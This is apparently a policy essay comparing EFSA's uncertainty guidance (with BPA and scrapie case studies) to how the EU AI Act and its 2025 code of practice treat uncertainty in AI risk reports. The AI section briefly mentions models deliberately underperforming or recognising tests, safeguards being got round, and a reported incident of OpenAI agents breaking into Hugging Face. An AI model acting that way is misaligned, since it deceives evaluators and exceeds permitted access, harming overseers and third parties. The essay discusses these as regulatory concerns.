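Ten panels tried out the draft guidance on 13 assessments, and EFSA held four training sessions in 2016 to prepare them. Afterwards it surveyed the working groups about the time and resources they needed and what the analysis added. In June 2017, 72 people attended a workshop on the results. They included outside experts who had done the work and officials from the European Commission's health and food safety department, who use EFSA's advice.

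*EFSA's guidance on Uncertainty in scientific risk assessment* (Verhagen, Merten and Robinson, 2018) reports that 71% of respondents agreed, and another 8% strongly agreed, that applying the guidance had improved transparency about uncertainty. Another 8% disagreed, and most of the rest did not know. But the panels found applying the guidance challenging, and it took extra time and resources.

The guidance was harder to apply in some fields than in others. Plant-health experts were already analysing uncertainty explicitly, and EFSA reported that decision-makers found this helpful. Panels in some other fields first had to work out how to fit such an analysis into their procedures.

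In one example from Verhagen and colleagues, plant-health experts estimated that 1.3 seed potatoes infested with a tiny worm, the potato rot nematode, would enter the EU in the following year, with a 50% probability that the number would be between 0.4 and 5. In another, animal-welfare experts gave a probability of 1–33% that a livestock fetus feels pain or distress while its mother is stunned or bled. Many scientists would hesitate to give a number, since nobody can measure a fetus's pain directly. Even so, a decision-maker can see from the range that the experts thought pain improbable but could not dismiss it.

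The workshop participants also agreed to split the draft into a brief "cookbook" with flow charts and a longer "textbook", according to EFSA's *Minutes of the 34th meeting of the Working Group on Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (2018), which include the minutes of earlier meetings.

The trial showed that very different panels could carry out the analysis and that most of the people involved saw some benefit, but not that the probabilities were accurate or that decisions improved. The survey collected opinions, largely from the people who had done the work, and EFSA does not seem to have had a second group assess the same questions without the guidance.

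### How far the roll-out has gone

EFSA began applying the guidance to general scientific areas in autumn 2018, after appointing new panels, and planned to extend it to regulated products once it had gained some experience.

This second stage has been slow, or at least poorly documented. EFSA's web page on uncertainty, whose latest entry dates from August 2023, still says that the guidance will be applied to regulated products "over coming years". Panels have applied it to some of these products, as in the assessments of combined pesticide residues, but those were large special projects that show little about how panels handle a company's routine application.

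EFSA planned a second assessment of the guidance's impact for 2021 or later, but appears not to have published any results. There also seems to be no published count of how many EFSA opinions state a probability. Panels have used the guidance in several prominent cases, but it is unclear whether they use it in most cases or only a few. Researchers could find out by drawing 100 recent opinions at random and recording whether each one lists its sources of uncertainty, gives a probability for its conclusion and repeats that probability in the summary.

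In November 2021, EFSA and the Commission held a two-day training workshop for decision-makers from the Commission and the member states. According to EFSA, participants found accessible information about uncertainty useful and suggested improvements.

The guidance has apparently not changed since 2018. EFSA's *Scientific Committee 123rd Plenary meeting* (2025) records work on revising guidance about nanoparticles, genotoxicity and default values, among other subjects, but does not mention revising the uncertainty guidance. This is only weak evidence that panels are satisfied with it, because, according to the same minutes, EFSA had no agreed process for deciding when a guidance document needs revision and did not always report whether a document was still valid. A project to correct this began in April 2024.

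Uncertainty analysis has also become part of other guidance. In February 2025 the Committee discussed a draft on read-across, a method of predicting a chemical's toxicity from data on similar chemicals. Members asked for clarification of its steps for assessing uncertainty, including which uncertainties are acceptable. EFSA had assigned decisions about acceptable uncertainty to decision-makers in 2018, but its scientists still needed to discuss how to handle them.

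### What the work costs

EFSA does not seem to have published how many hours or how much money uncertainty analysis takes, but individual assessments show what takes time. The one on pesticides and the nervous system needed seven experts and a three-day meeting, which turned out to be too short. Panels also need training, facilitators and sometimes a statistician.

EFSA publishes over 500 assessments and reports a year, so even a little extra work on each one adds up. If uncertainty analysis took ten experts one extra day each per publication, EFSA would need more than 5,000 additional expert days a year. This figure is only illustrative, but it shows why the guidance lets assessors make a single collective judgement when that is enough for the decision.

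In 2025 EFSA was also trying to speed up its assessments and reduce a backlog. Nothing in the minutes connects the backlog with uncertainty analysis, but the analysis is an extra step that takes time from the same experts.

Verhagen and colleagues justify the effort with the example of the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, in the United States. Forecasters predicted that the river would rise to 49 feet, and the levees were 51 feet high. But the forecast had a margin of error of nine feet in either direction, so the river could easily overflow. The flood cost $3–4 billion, and the forecasters lost credibility. The example is a good argument for reporting a margin of error, which need not take long. It is less useful for deciding whether a quick judgement of that margin is enough or several experts should spend three days on it.

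### A light application

A report on atypical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, is an example of a quick judgement. From 2013, EU rules required two years of extra testing in any flock or herd with a confirmed case. The Commission was preparing to end this requirement at member states' request, and asked EFSA whether the test results contained any evidence that the disease is contagious.

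*Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring of atypical scrapie* (Arnold, Ru and colleagues, 2021) examined tests on 41,860 sheep from 742 affected flocks. The tests found 35 further cases in 28 flocks. The disease was 1.56 times as common in affected flocks as in others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 2.51, so there might have been no difference. Tests in 76 affected goat herds found no further cases.

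The team also simulated the spread of the disease in flocks, running each of two scenarios 10,000 times. In one, the disease was contagious, and in the other, each sheep independently had the same probability of developing it. The total number of detected cases came within 15 of the real total in 132 runs of the contagious scenario and in 1,578 runs of the other.

Taken at face value, this is fairly strong evidence. Someone who began by considering the two scenarios equally probable, and who relied only on the simulation, would end up about 92% sure that the disease is not contagious:

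1,578 / (1,578 + 132) ≈ 0.92

Arnold and colleagues were much less sure, putting the probability that the disease is not contagious at 50–66%. They reached this range by consensus rather than calculation. Their caution was reasonable, because the testing had limited ability to detect the disease and the simulation depended on uncertain assumptions.

This took far less work than scoring 34 sources of uncertainty and running a second simulation, as the pesticide experts had done, but it still gave the Commission important information. The range of 50–66% showed that the experts only slightly favoured one answer to the question of whether the disease can spread between animals under natural conditions. The report also concludes that there is "no new evidence" that it can, and an official who read only that might have thought the question was settled.

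Other scientists cannot easily check a consensus range. They can read the reasons for caution, but they cannot recalculate the step from the simulation to 50–66% or see which reason mattered most. That may be acceptable for a decision about extra testing of sheep. If much more had depended on the answer, the Commission would have had good reason to ask for a fuller analysis.

### Should the public hear about uncertainty?

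EFSA's 2015 consultation on the draft drew 288 comments from 33 parties. Besides the objections to subjective probability, critics worried about the consequences of publishing EFSA's uncertainty analyses. Lofstedt and Bouder (2017) set out this concern in detail in *Evidence based uncertainty analysis*, drawing partly on 51 interviews with policymakers and regulators. Their funders included a Dutch ministry and the drug company Merck.

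They did not want EFSA to hide uncertainty from decision-makers. They thought the British government would probably have lost less public trust over mad cow disease if it had been open about the uncertain link with human illness. But they expected many members of the public to misunderstand information about uncertainty and some interest groups to misuse it.

Lofstedt and Bouder took most of their evidence about the public from 1990s studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic. Many participants preferred to be told simply whether a substance was safe. Some took a range of estimates as a sign that the government agency was incompetent or dishonest. If scientists disagreed about an environmental health risk, 65% would assume that the worst case was true. Lofstedt and Bouder also cite a 2003 study of genetically modified food and pesticides, which found that admitting uncertainty could make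 these hazards seem out of control and therefore more serious. EFSA risked losing public trust, as 64% of Europeans trusted food-safety agencies in a 2010 survey.

Lofstedt and Bouder feared that campaigners would quote EFSA's analyses out of context. Opponents of climate policy had already misused scientific uncertainty to argue for delay, and other groups had misused it to demand bans on chemicals that may disrupt hormones. Lofstedt and Bouder also thought regulators might rely more on the precautionary principle and ban substances because they could do harm, without considering how likely that harm was at the amounts people consume.

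EFSA's Scientific Committee accepted that openness would bring closer scrutiny, but saw this as a reason to improve its assessments and explain them better. It also replied that decision-makers, not assessors, apply the precautionary principle and need to know the degree of uncertainty to apply it well.

Sahlin and Troffaes answered more directly in *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty in scientific opinions*. They separated what assessors tell decision-makers from what either group tells the public. They argued that even if the public reacts badly to uncertainty, assessors should not withhold it from the officials making the decision. They also asked what would happen if someone accused an assessor of having hidden uncertainty.

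This reply is convincing because most of the studies Lofstedt and Bouder cite concern ordinary readers. The findings matter for how EFSA words a press release, but they do not justify leaving uncertainty out of a scientific opinion. However, the separation cannot be complete, because EFSA publishes its opinions and anyone can quote them.

Lofstedt and Bouder have a stronger case when they ask EFSA to test its messages before using them. Sahlin and Troffaes agree that messages should be tested, but suggest that good logical arguments may sometimes make case studies unnecessary for methods of analysis. That is true of probability bounds analysis, which has a mathematical proof, but no proof can establish that experts' judgements are accurate or that readers understand them.

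EFSA commissioned research on its audiences. *Recipe writing with uncertain ingredients* explains that earlier studies disagreed about how best to communicate uncertainty and that little evidence existed on non-technical audiences. The resulting focus groups and survey helped EFSA write its 2019 communication guidance, but many gaps remained. A social scientist who worked on that guidance told EFSA that for many practical questions "there is insufficient evidence available".

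In March 2019, researchers and practitioners discussed both of EFSA's guidance documents at the Royal Society in London. *Evidence based uncertainty* (Osman, Ayton and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include Lofstedt and Bouder, summarises the meeting. It praises EFSA for "path breaking work" and asks the agency to test its claims empirically, check whether consumers and other groups understand its statements, and produce a shorter, more user-friendly text. EFSA had already published a concise version in 2018, so the request for a shorter text suggests that some readers found even the "cookbook" difficult.

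In 2016 Magda Osman's *Making a meal out of uncertainty* recommended caution about extending EFSA's approach to other European agencies. The reasons for caution remain, mainly because so little of EFSA's experience since then has been evaluated.

### Bisphenol A and a limit 20,000 times lower

The best-known dispute over an EFSA assessment that used the new approach concerns bisphenol A (BPA). Manufacturers use BPA to make hard plastic for food containers and reusable bottles, and linings for food cans. Small amounts can pass into food.

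In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it replaced this with 0.2 nanograms, a limit 20,000 times lower.

In *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health related to the presence of bisphenol A*, Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) based the new limit on an effect on the immune system. In the key study, pregnant mice drank water containing bisphenol A (BPA), and researchers later measured the share of Th17 cells, immune cells that play a part in inflammation, in their offspring's spleens. At the middle of three doses, the share of these cells in female offspring rose from about 1.2% to about 2.1%.

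From these results, EFSA calculated a cautious estimate of the dose that would raise the share of Th17 cells by 40%. It was 530 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. The panel then derived the limit for people in three steps:

- Mice and people process BPA differently, so the panel multiplied the dose by 0.0155 to find the equivalent human dose: 530 × 0.0155 ≈ 8.2 nanograms.
- It divided this by 2.5, in case people are more sensitive than mice, and by 10 for differences between people: 8.2 / 25 ≈ 0.33 nanograms.
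- It divided the result by an extra factor of 2, which came from the uncertainty analysis: 8.2 / 50 ≈ 0.16 nanograms, which it rounded to 0.2.

The extra factor therefore explains very little of the 20,000-fold fall. Without it, the panel would presumably have rounded 0.33 to 0.3, so the uncertainty analysis lowered the published limit only from 0.3 to 0.2.

New data on how the human body processes BPA made a bigger difference. They indicated that about four times as much BPA reaches the blood as EFSA had assumed in 2015, which made the equivalent human dose about four times lower. Most of the remaining fall came from using Th17 cells instead of increased kidney weight in mice, the basis for the 2015 limit.

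EFSA had also added an extra uncertainty factor in 2015, because it was unsure about effects on the immune system, reproduction and several other functions. In 2023, unlike in 2015, the panel based the size of the factor on a probability.

### How 57–73% became a factor of 2

The BPA panel had to assess many unusual studies. Some suggested that effects might occur below 8.2 nanograms, but the data were not good enough to calculate a reliable dose for those effects. The panel also had doubts about the Th17 result.

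The experts considered all the effects seen in animals that would be relevant and harmful to people. On average, they judged it 57–73% probable that the lowest dose causing any of these effects was below 8.2 nanograms.

The panel considered this high enough to justify an extra factor. It chose 2 because the experts thought the lowest harmful dose was about as likely to be above half of 8.2 nanograms as below it. (The "lowest harmful dose" here means what a good analysis of the animal data would estimate, converted to a human dose.)

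This is more informative than adding a factor of 2 without explanation. Other scientists can see what the factor covers and argue for a different probability. They can also question the 50% target. If the panel had wanted to be 90% sure that the lowest harmful dose was above the adjusted figure, it would have needed a larger factor. Under EFSA's guidance, decision-makers should decide how sure to be, but the panel appears to have chosen 50% itself.

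The average also does not show how much the experts disagreed. Lambré and colleagues report that the experts differed substantially over allergic lung inflammation and over cellular immunity, the group of effects that includes the increase in Th17 cells. These two groups of effects most influenced the probabilities for low doses. An average of about 65% could mean that everyone was close to 65%, or that half the experts were at 95% and half at 35%. The summary does not give the range of individual experts' answers, except to say that it was wider than 57–73%.

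The panel left one source of uncertainty unquantified because it had no relevant data or guidance. An increase in Th17 cells is an intermediate effect, meaning a change in the body that may lead to illness but is not itself an illness. The uncertainty was whether this called for another factor and, if so, how large that factor should be.

The opinion also used words less carefully than numbers. Its abstract calls it "Unlikely to Very Unlikely" that BPA damages genetic material directly. On EFSA's standard scale this would mean a probability of 5–33%. The guidance recommends printing the percentages, but the abstract leaves them out.

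### A thousandfold disagreement

Other scientists objected mainly to the panel's reliance on the Th17 study. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) calculated its own limit in 2023, using a probabilistic method and studies of sperm counts in rats. Its limit was 0.2 micrograms, 1,000 times EFSA's.

*Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) sets out the competing limits, given below in nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

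| Year | Agency | Limit | Effect used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | Lower organ weights in rats and mice |
| 2015 | EFSA | 4,000 (temporary) | Changes in the kidneys of mice |
| 2021 | EFSA (draft) | 0.04 | More Th17 cells in mice |
| 2023 | EFSA | 0.2 | More Th17 cells in mice |
| 2023 | BfR | 200 | Lower sperm counts in rats |

When EFSA and another EU or national agency disagree on an important scientific question, the 2002 regulation requires them to resolve the difference or publish a joint document about it. EFSA published such documents with BfR and with the European Medicines Agency. Leist and colleagues, writing for the German Research Foundation's food-safety commission, report that these and other bodies mainly questioned whether more Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen lead to any harm, and whether the same change occurs in people.

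Leist and colleagues also objected that nobody had repeated the experiment and that the raw data were not available. The researchers had not specified what the mice ate, although ordinary mouse feed often contains soy, which can act like a hormone and affect Th17 cells. A large American research programme had given animals much higher doses of BPA without finding signs of inflammation. Leist and colleagues concluded that the study could suggest ideas for further research but was not an adequate basis for a limit.

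EFSA's panel had pointed out that Th17 cells contribute to inflammation in autoimmune diseases and some forms of asthma, and had concluded that the increase in these cells met the accepted definition of a harmful effect. It also had studies of ovaries, sperm movement and uric acid, which gave doses at most seven times higher than the Th17 study did.

If EFSA had dropped the Th17 study, the highest of those other doses it could have used was about 57 nanograms. Dividing by 25 would have given a limit of about 2.3 nanograms, still almost 90 times lower than BfR's. This suggests that the two agencies differed about the value of several studies.

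Both agencies had experience with uncertainty analysis, so inexperience does not explain why they differed. BfR had its own guidance, and by 2017 the two agencies were comparing their approaches in a joint project, according to EFSA's minutes. Thorhallur Halldorsson and Andrew Hart helped write both EFSA's guidance and the BPA opinion.

### What the uncertainty analysis settled

The analysis settled how much to lower the limit to account for doubts about the lowest harmful dose, but it relied on the panel's reading of the studies and did not establish whether that reading was right. The experts' probability was their own judgment of the evidence, and a panel that distrusted the same studies would have given a different probability.

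The extra factor of 2 also made no difference to EFSA's main conclusion, that BPA in food was a health concern. The panel reached that conclusion by comparing the new limit with estimates of how much BPA people consumed, based mostly on data from 2008 to 2012. Estimated intake exceeded the limit by a factor of hundreds or thousands in every age group.

Which agency's limit was right mattered far more. The exposure estimates were 100–400 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day for adults and 200–900 for children. Adults' intake was therefore between half and twice BfR's limit of 200 nanograms, and children's was between one and 4.5 times that limit. Restrictions on BPA had probably reduced exposure since those data were collected, so anyone who accepted BfR's limit would need current data to decide whether there was still a problem. Under EFSA's limit, new data would hardly matter unless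 exposure had fallen several hundredfold.

In December 2024 the European Commission banned BPA in materials that come into contact with food, with some exceptions and transition periods. The explicit uncertainty analysis can have had little to do with the ban, although a ban after an uncertain assessment may look like the outcome that Lofstedt and Bouder had feared. The analysis changed the limit much less than the choice of studies did, and EFSA would have had to make that choice even without the 2018 guidance.

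A better use of probability might have been to measure the disagreement between the agencies. Experts from EFSA, BfR and the European Medicines Agency could have separately answered the same well-defined questions, such as how likely an independent laboratory was to find the same increase in Th17 cells. Large differences in their answers would have shown the Commission which scientific question divided them. If the answers had been close, the agencies would have had to look for another reason for their disagreement, such as how cautious each wanted to be.

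An experiment could then have tested their answers. Leist and colleagues suggest repeating the mouse study with additional, higher doses to see whether Th17 cells continue to increase and whether inflammation follows. They also recommend allowing agencies to commission such studies when the evidence is contradictory, because most European agencies only evaluate data that others have produced. EFSA's analysis had already shown that effects on the immune system accounted for much of the uncertainty, which made them a good place to start.

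## What EU law asks AI developers to say about uncertainty

EFSA's guidance binds the scientists who assess a pesticide, not the company that sells it. The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess the risks themselves, and a code of practice from 2025 sets out what they should report to the AI Office. The code mentions uncertainty in several places, but a developer can follow it without stating how certain its conclusion is.

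### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the provision, *Article 55*, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

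Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and keep track of serious incidents and report them.

Article 55 does not mention uncertainty, but the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A developer therefore cannot assess a risk without judging how probable the harm is. The Act does not specify how developers should express that judgement or how much they should disclose about its basis.

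### A voluntary code with most of the large developers

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in such details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

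The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, so many of the signatories probably have no model that it covers.

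Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still show the Commission that they comply with Article 55, by what the article calls "alternative adequate means". Signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

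### From scenarios to an estimate

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full. Signatories first identify a model's systemic risks. They must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm might happen, with an "appropriate" number and level of detail.

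They next collect evidence from published research, past incidents, expert interviews and tests of the model. They use this evidence for risk modelling, which the chapter defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways that could lead to harm. A pathway for a cyberattack might involve finding a software flaw, writing code that exploits it and then getting past the victim's defences. This resembles an AND model in EFSA's guidance, but signatories do not have to give a probability for each step or calculate a combined probability.

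Measure 3.4 then requires them to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so numbers are optional. It may be given as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form. The chapter gives three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a matrix entry with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros.

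The second example would fail EFSA's rules on almost every point. On EFSA's scale, "unlikely" means 10–33%, an alarming probability for a major cyberattack. A developer might use the same word for a probability of one in a million, and the AI Office could not tell which was meant. "High" is ambiguous too, and the example gives no time period, so readers do not know whether the harm is unlikely this year or for as long as the model is in use.

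A percentage alone would not show which uncertainties it covers. Suppose a developer reports a 1–2% probability that its model will contribute to a major cyberattack within a year. If the developer considered every source of uncertainty it had identified, this is an overall judgement in EFSA's sense. If the developer calculated the figure by assuming that the tests had revealed everything the model can do, it is a conditional conclusion, and the real probability could be much higher. Under Measure 3.4, the developer does not have to say which of the two it is reporting.

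Signatories have to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation. A lawyer could argue that these now include probabilities, but the argument is weak as long as "moderate" is an acceptable answer under the same measure.

The chapter is more explicit about uncertainty in forecasts. Each signatory has a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general. In it, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The chapter has no similar phrase for the estimate of the risk itself.

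### A safety margin of no particular size

After estimating the risks, the developer decides whether they are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it does this mainly by defining its own tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and checking which ones the model has reached. It has to justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. In EFSA's system, the decision-maker determines what is acceptable.

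Uncertainty enters this decision through a safety margin. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to take account of uncertainties in three areas:

- The risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
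- The safeguards may fail, for instance because someone gets round them.

This is the code's most substantial rule about uncertainty, and in some ways it is a good one. It lists the weaknesses most likely to matter, and it applies to the decision itself rather than to an annex. The reference to the accuracy of past assessments is particularly useful, since EFSA has hardly tested the accuracy of its own experts' probabilities. But a developer can learn from past assessments only if their predictions were precise enough to check, and a word like "moderate" is too vague for that.

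The margin must be appropriate, but it has no prescribed size or stated purpose. Suppose a developer sets a tier at solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks and treats any score below 50% as acceptable. Its model scores 48%. The margin of ten percentage points is large enough if better tools and instructions would raise the score by five points, to 53%, but too small if they would raise it by 15 points, to 63%. The developer could report its margin truthfully without indicating which case is more likely.

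The developer could express its uncertainty as a probability bound, such as being 95% certain that the model would solve less than 60% of the tasks with the best tools attackers are likely to have in the next six months. The AI Office could then question the 95% figure, the six-month period or the assumptions about tools. It would still need separate evidence that a score below 60% means the risk of real attacks is acceptable.

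Researchers have checked toxicology's factor of 100 against data on chemicals. Margins that each AI developer chooses for each model are much harder to check this way, because there is no common margin to compare with outcomes.

The code also lets signatories do less, such as skip outside evaluation, for models that resemble an earlier "safe reference model". They must allow for measurement errors and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". But a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can qualify as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so it may never have gone through the full assessment. In that case, the shortcut has the same weakness as an uncalibrated EFSA procedure.

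### Rigorous tests and what they leave uncertain

Model evaluations, the tests that provide much of the evidence, have to meet three standards:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Developers can show this through large samples, repeated runs and checks that the model had not seen the test questions in training.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
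- Reproducibility means that others can obtain the same result with the same data and methods.

Testers must also minimise the risk that they bring out too little of the model's ability or that the model deliberately underperforms. They must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. Under the chapter, 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

These standards cover several entries on EFSA's checklist, including sampling, measurement and extrapolation. They should improve the evidence, and in this respect the code is more technically detailed than EFSA's guidance. But they mainly set out how to reduce uncertainty. A developer can meet every standard and still be unsure whether its model recognised the test, and the standards do not require it to estimate how much that doubt should lower confidence in the result.

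In one case the chapter does link a gap in testing to the final decision. If a signatory looks for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, it must consider the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to say how large that uncertainty is.

### What goes into a Model Report

The developer brings all this together in a Model Report and gives the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. The report is unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 working days if the developer acts in good faith and sends the reasons for its decision first.

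The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold. It also contains the risk estimates, the risk modelling results, all relevant test results and the limitations of the safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can form its own impression.

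The chapter requires a developer to explain "uncertainties and assumptions" in only one part of the report, which covers how people will use the model and build it into other products. If the developer does not know how many customers will connect the model to their email, for example, it has to explain that. There is no equivalent requirement to explain that it does not know whether its tests measured the right thing. Some of that uncertainty should emerge from the details of the safety margin, but how much depends on the developer.

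Signatories update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or one of the listed conditions being met. For their most capable models, they generally update it at least every six months. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive information from it.

### The code beside EFSA's rules

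The table compares the chapter with five things EFSA asks of its assessors. EFSA requires four of them and strongly recommends the fifth, the overall probability. It asks for less detail in routine and urgent work.

| EFSA's demand | Closest rule in the code | Status in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined question | Tiers must be measurable, but scenarios need not specify how much harm, to whom or by when | Partly required |
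| A list of the sources of uncertainty | Uncertainties about the model's use, limitations of safeguards, and details of a margin that covers three areas | Partly required |
| An overall probability | An estimate of the probability of harm, which may be in words and need not cover all identified sources | Partly required |
| A list of unquantified sources | None | Absent |
| Stated conditions | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and assumptions about use | Required |

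The code comes closest to EFSA's guidance in the last row. "This conclusion holds only if nobody finds a way round the filter" and "this justification fails if somebody finds a way round the filter" contain the same information. The duty to update the report means the developer has to reconsider its decision when the condition comes true. But the wording suits future events better than present ignorance. A developer may not think of "our tests may have missed something" as a condition that could materialise.

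As the fourth row shows, developers do not have to list what an estimate leaves out. Without such a list, a reader cannot tell whether "unlikely" covers the possibility of a flawed test. EFSA's ban on calling an unquantified source of uncertainty "minor" has no counterpart either, so a developer may dismiss a doubt without giving a probability.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more broadly that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the law does not make them disclose these as decisions. This is slightly too strong for signatories, who must describe how they decided to proceed, keep track of "key decisions" in the risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But she is right that the AI Office would have to know what to ask for.

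GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found a similar problem with evaluations of biological risk in its report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are difficult to compare. GovAI recommends a standardised format for reporting how much a model would help someone cause biological harm. An agreed scale of probabilities would also make estimates of the risk easier to compare.

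### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office require a developer to hand over documents and information beyond what the report contains. The Office could use this power to ask how probable the developer thinks it is that the model underperformed in a test, or which sources of uncertainty the risk estimate leaves out. The Act does not clearly oblige a company to carry out a new analysis just to answer such a question, though a company that has already done the analysis would find it harder to refuse.

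If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent AI experts who advise on enforcement. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation.

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026) lets the Commission request access to source code and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as well as every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market because of an apparent infringement before opening formal proceedings.

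Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). They also apply to companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A developer would therefore take a legal risk under this rule if it left out a serious doubt of its own when answering a direct question about uncertainty, but not if it was never asked.

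The AI Office has few staff to make such requests. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A probability and a short list of omissions at the front of each report would be especially useful to a small staff, because they would show it which of several hundred pages to check first.

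### The first months of enforcement

Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. In its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission also announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September. He reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since he represents AI developers in their dealings with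 the Office.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September about the incidents with the company's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

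The Commission has issued a form for documenting models under the code's Transparency chapter and a template for summarising training data, but it does not appear to have issued one for Model Reports. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, shows what more detailed guidance could look like. It interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. A similar report on risk estimates and safety margins could draw on EFSA's experience.

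### Ways to adopt an EFSA-style rule

EFSA was able to adopt its rule because it was instructing its own panels and staff. The AI Office could do the same for the evaluations it carries out under Article 92, without any new law. To require the same of companies, the EU would need to use one of the other routes in the table.

| Route | Who acts | How binding on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the AI Office's own evaluations | AI Office | Not binding on them |
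| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding, but they show how the Commission will apply the Act |
| Revised code | AI Office, outside experts and companies | Voluntary, with other adequate means as the alternative |
| Approval of the code for the whole EU | Commission, with a committee of member states | Gives the code "general validity", with uncertain effect on companies that have not signed |
| Common rules in place of a code | Commission, with the same committee | Binding, but available only if there is no adequate code |
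| Harmonised technical standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but compliance creates a presumption that the developer meets the duties covered |
| Amendment of the AI Act | European Parliament and member states | Binding on all |

Guidelines would be the quickest route that affects companies. The Commission could attach percentages to words such as "unlikely", explain what a good account of a safety margin contains, and provide a template with a space for unquantified sources of uncertainty. The chapter states that it should be read together with any guidance from the AI Office. But it would be awkward for guidelines to forbid verbal estimates while the code expressly allows them.

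Removing that option would require revising the code. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate revisions as appropriate, and the drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. A revision could add one sentence to Measure 3.4 requiring a numerical range, and one line to the contents of the Model Report requiring a list of what the range leaves out. Companies might refuse to sign the new text. They would then have to persuade the Commission that another method was adequate, and GovAI points out that the code informs how the Commission judges such methods.

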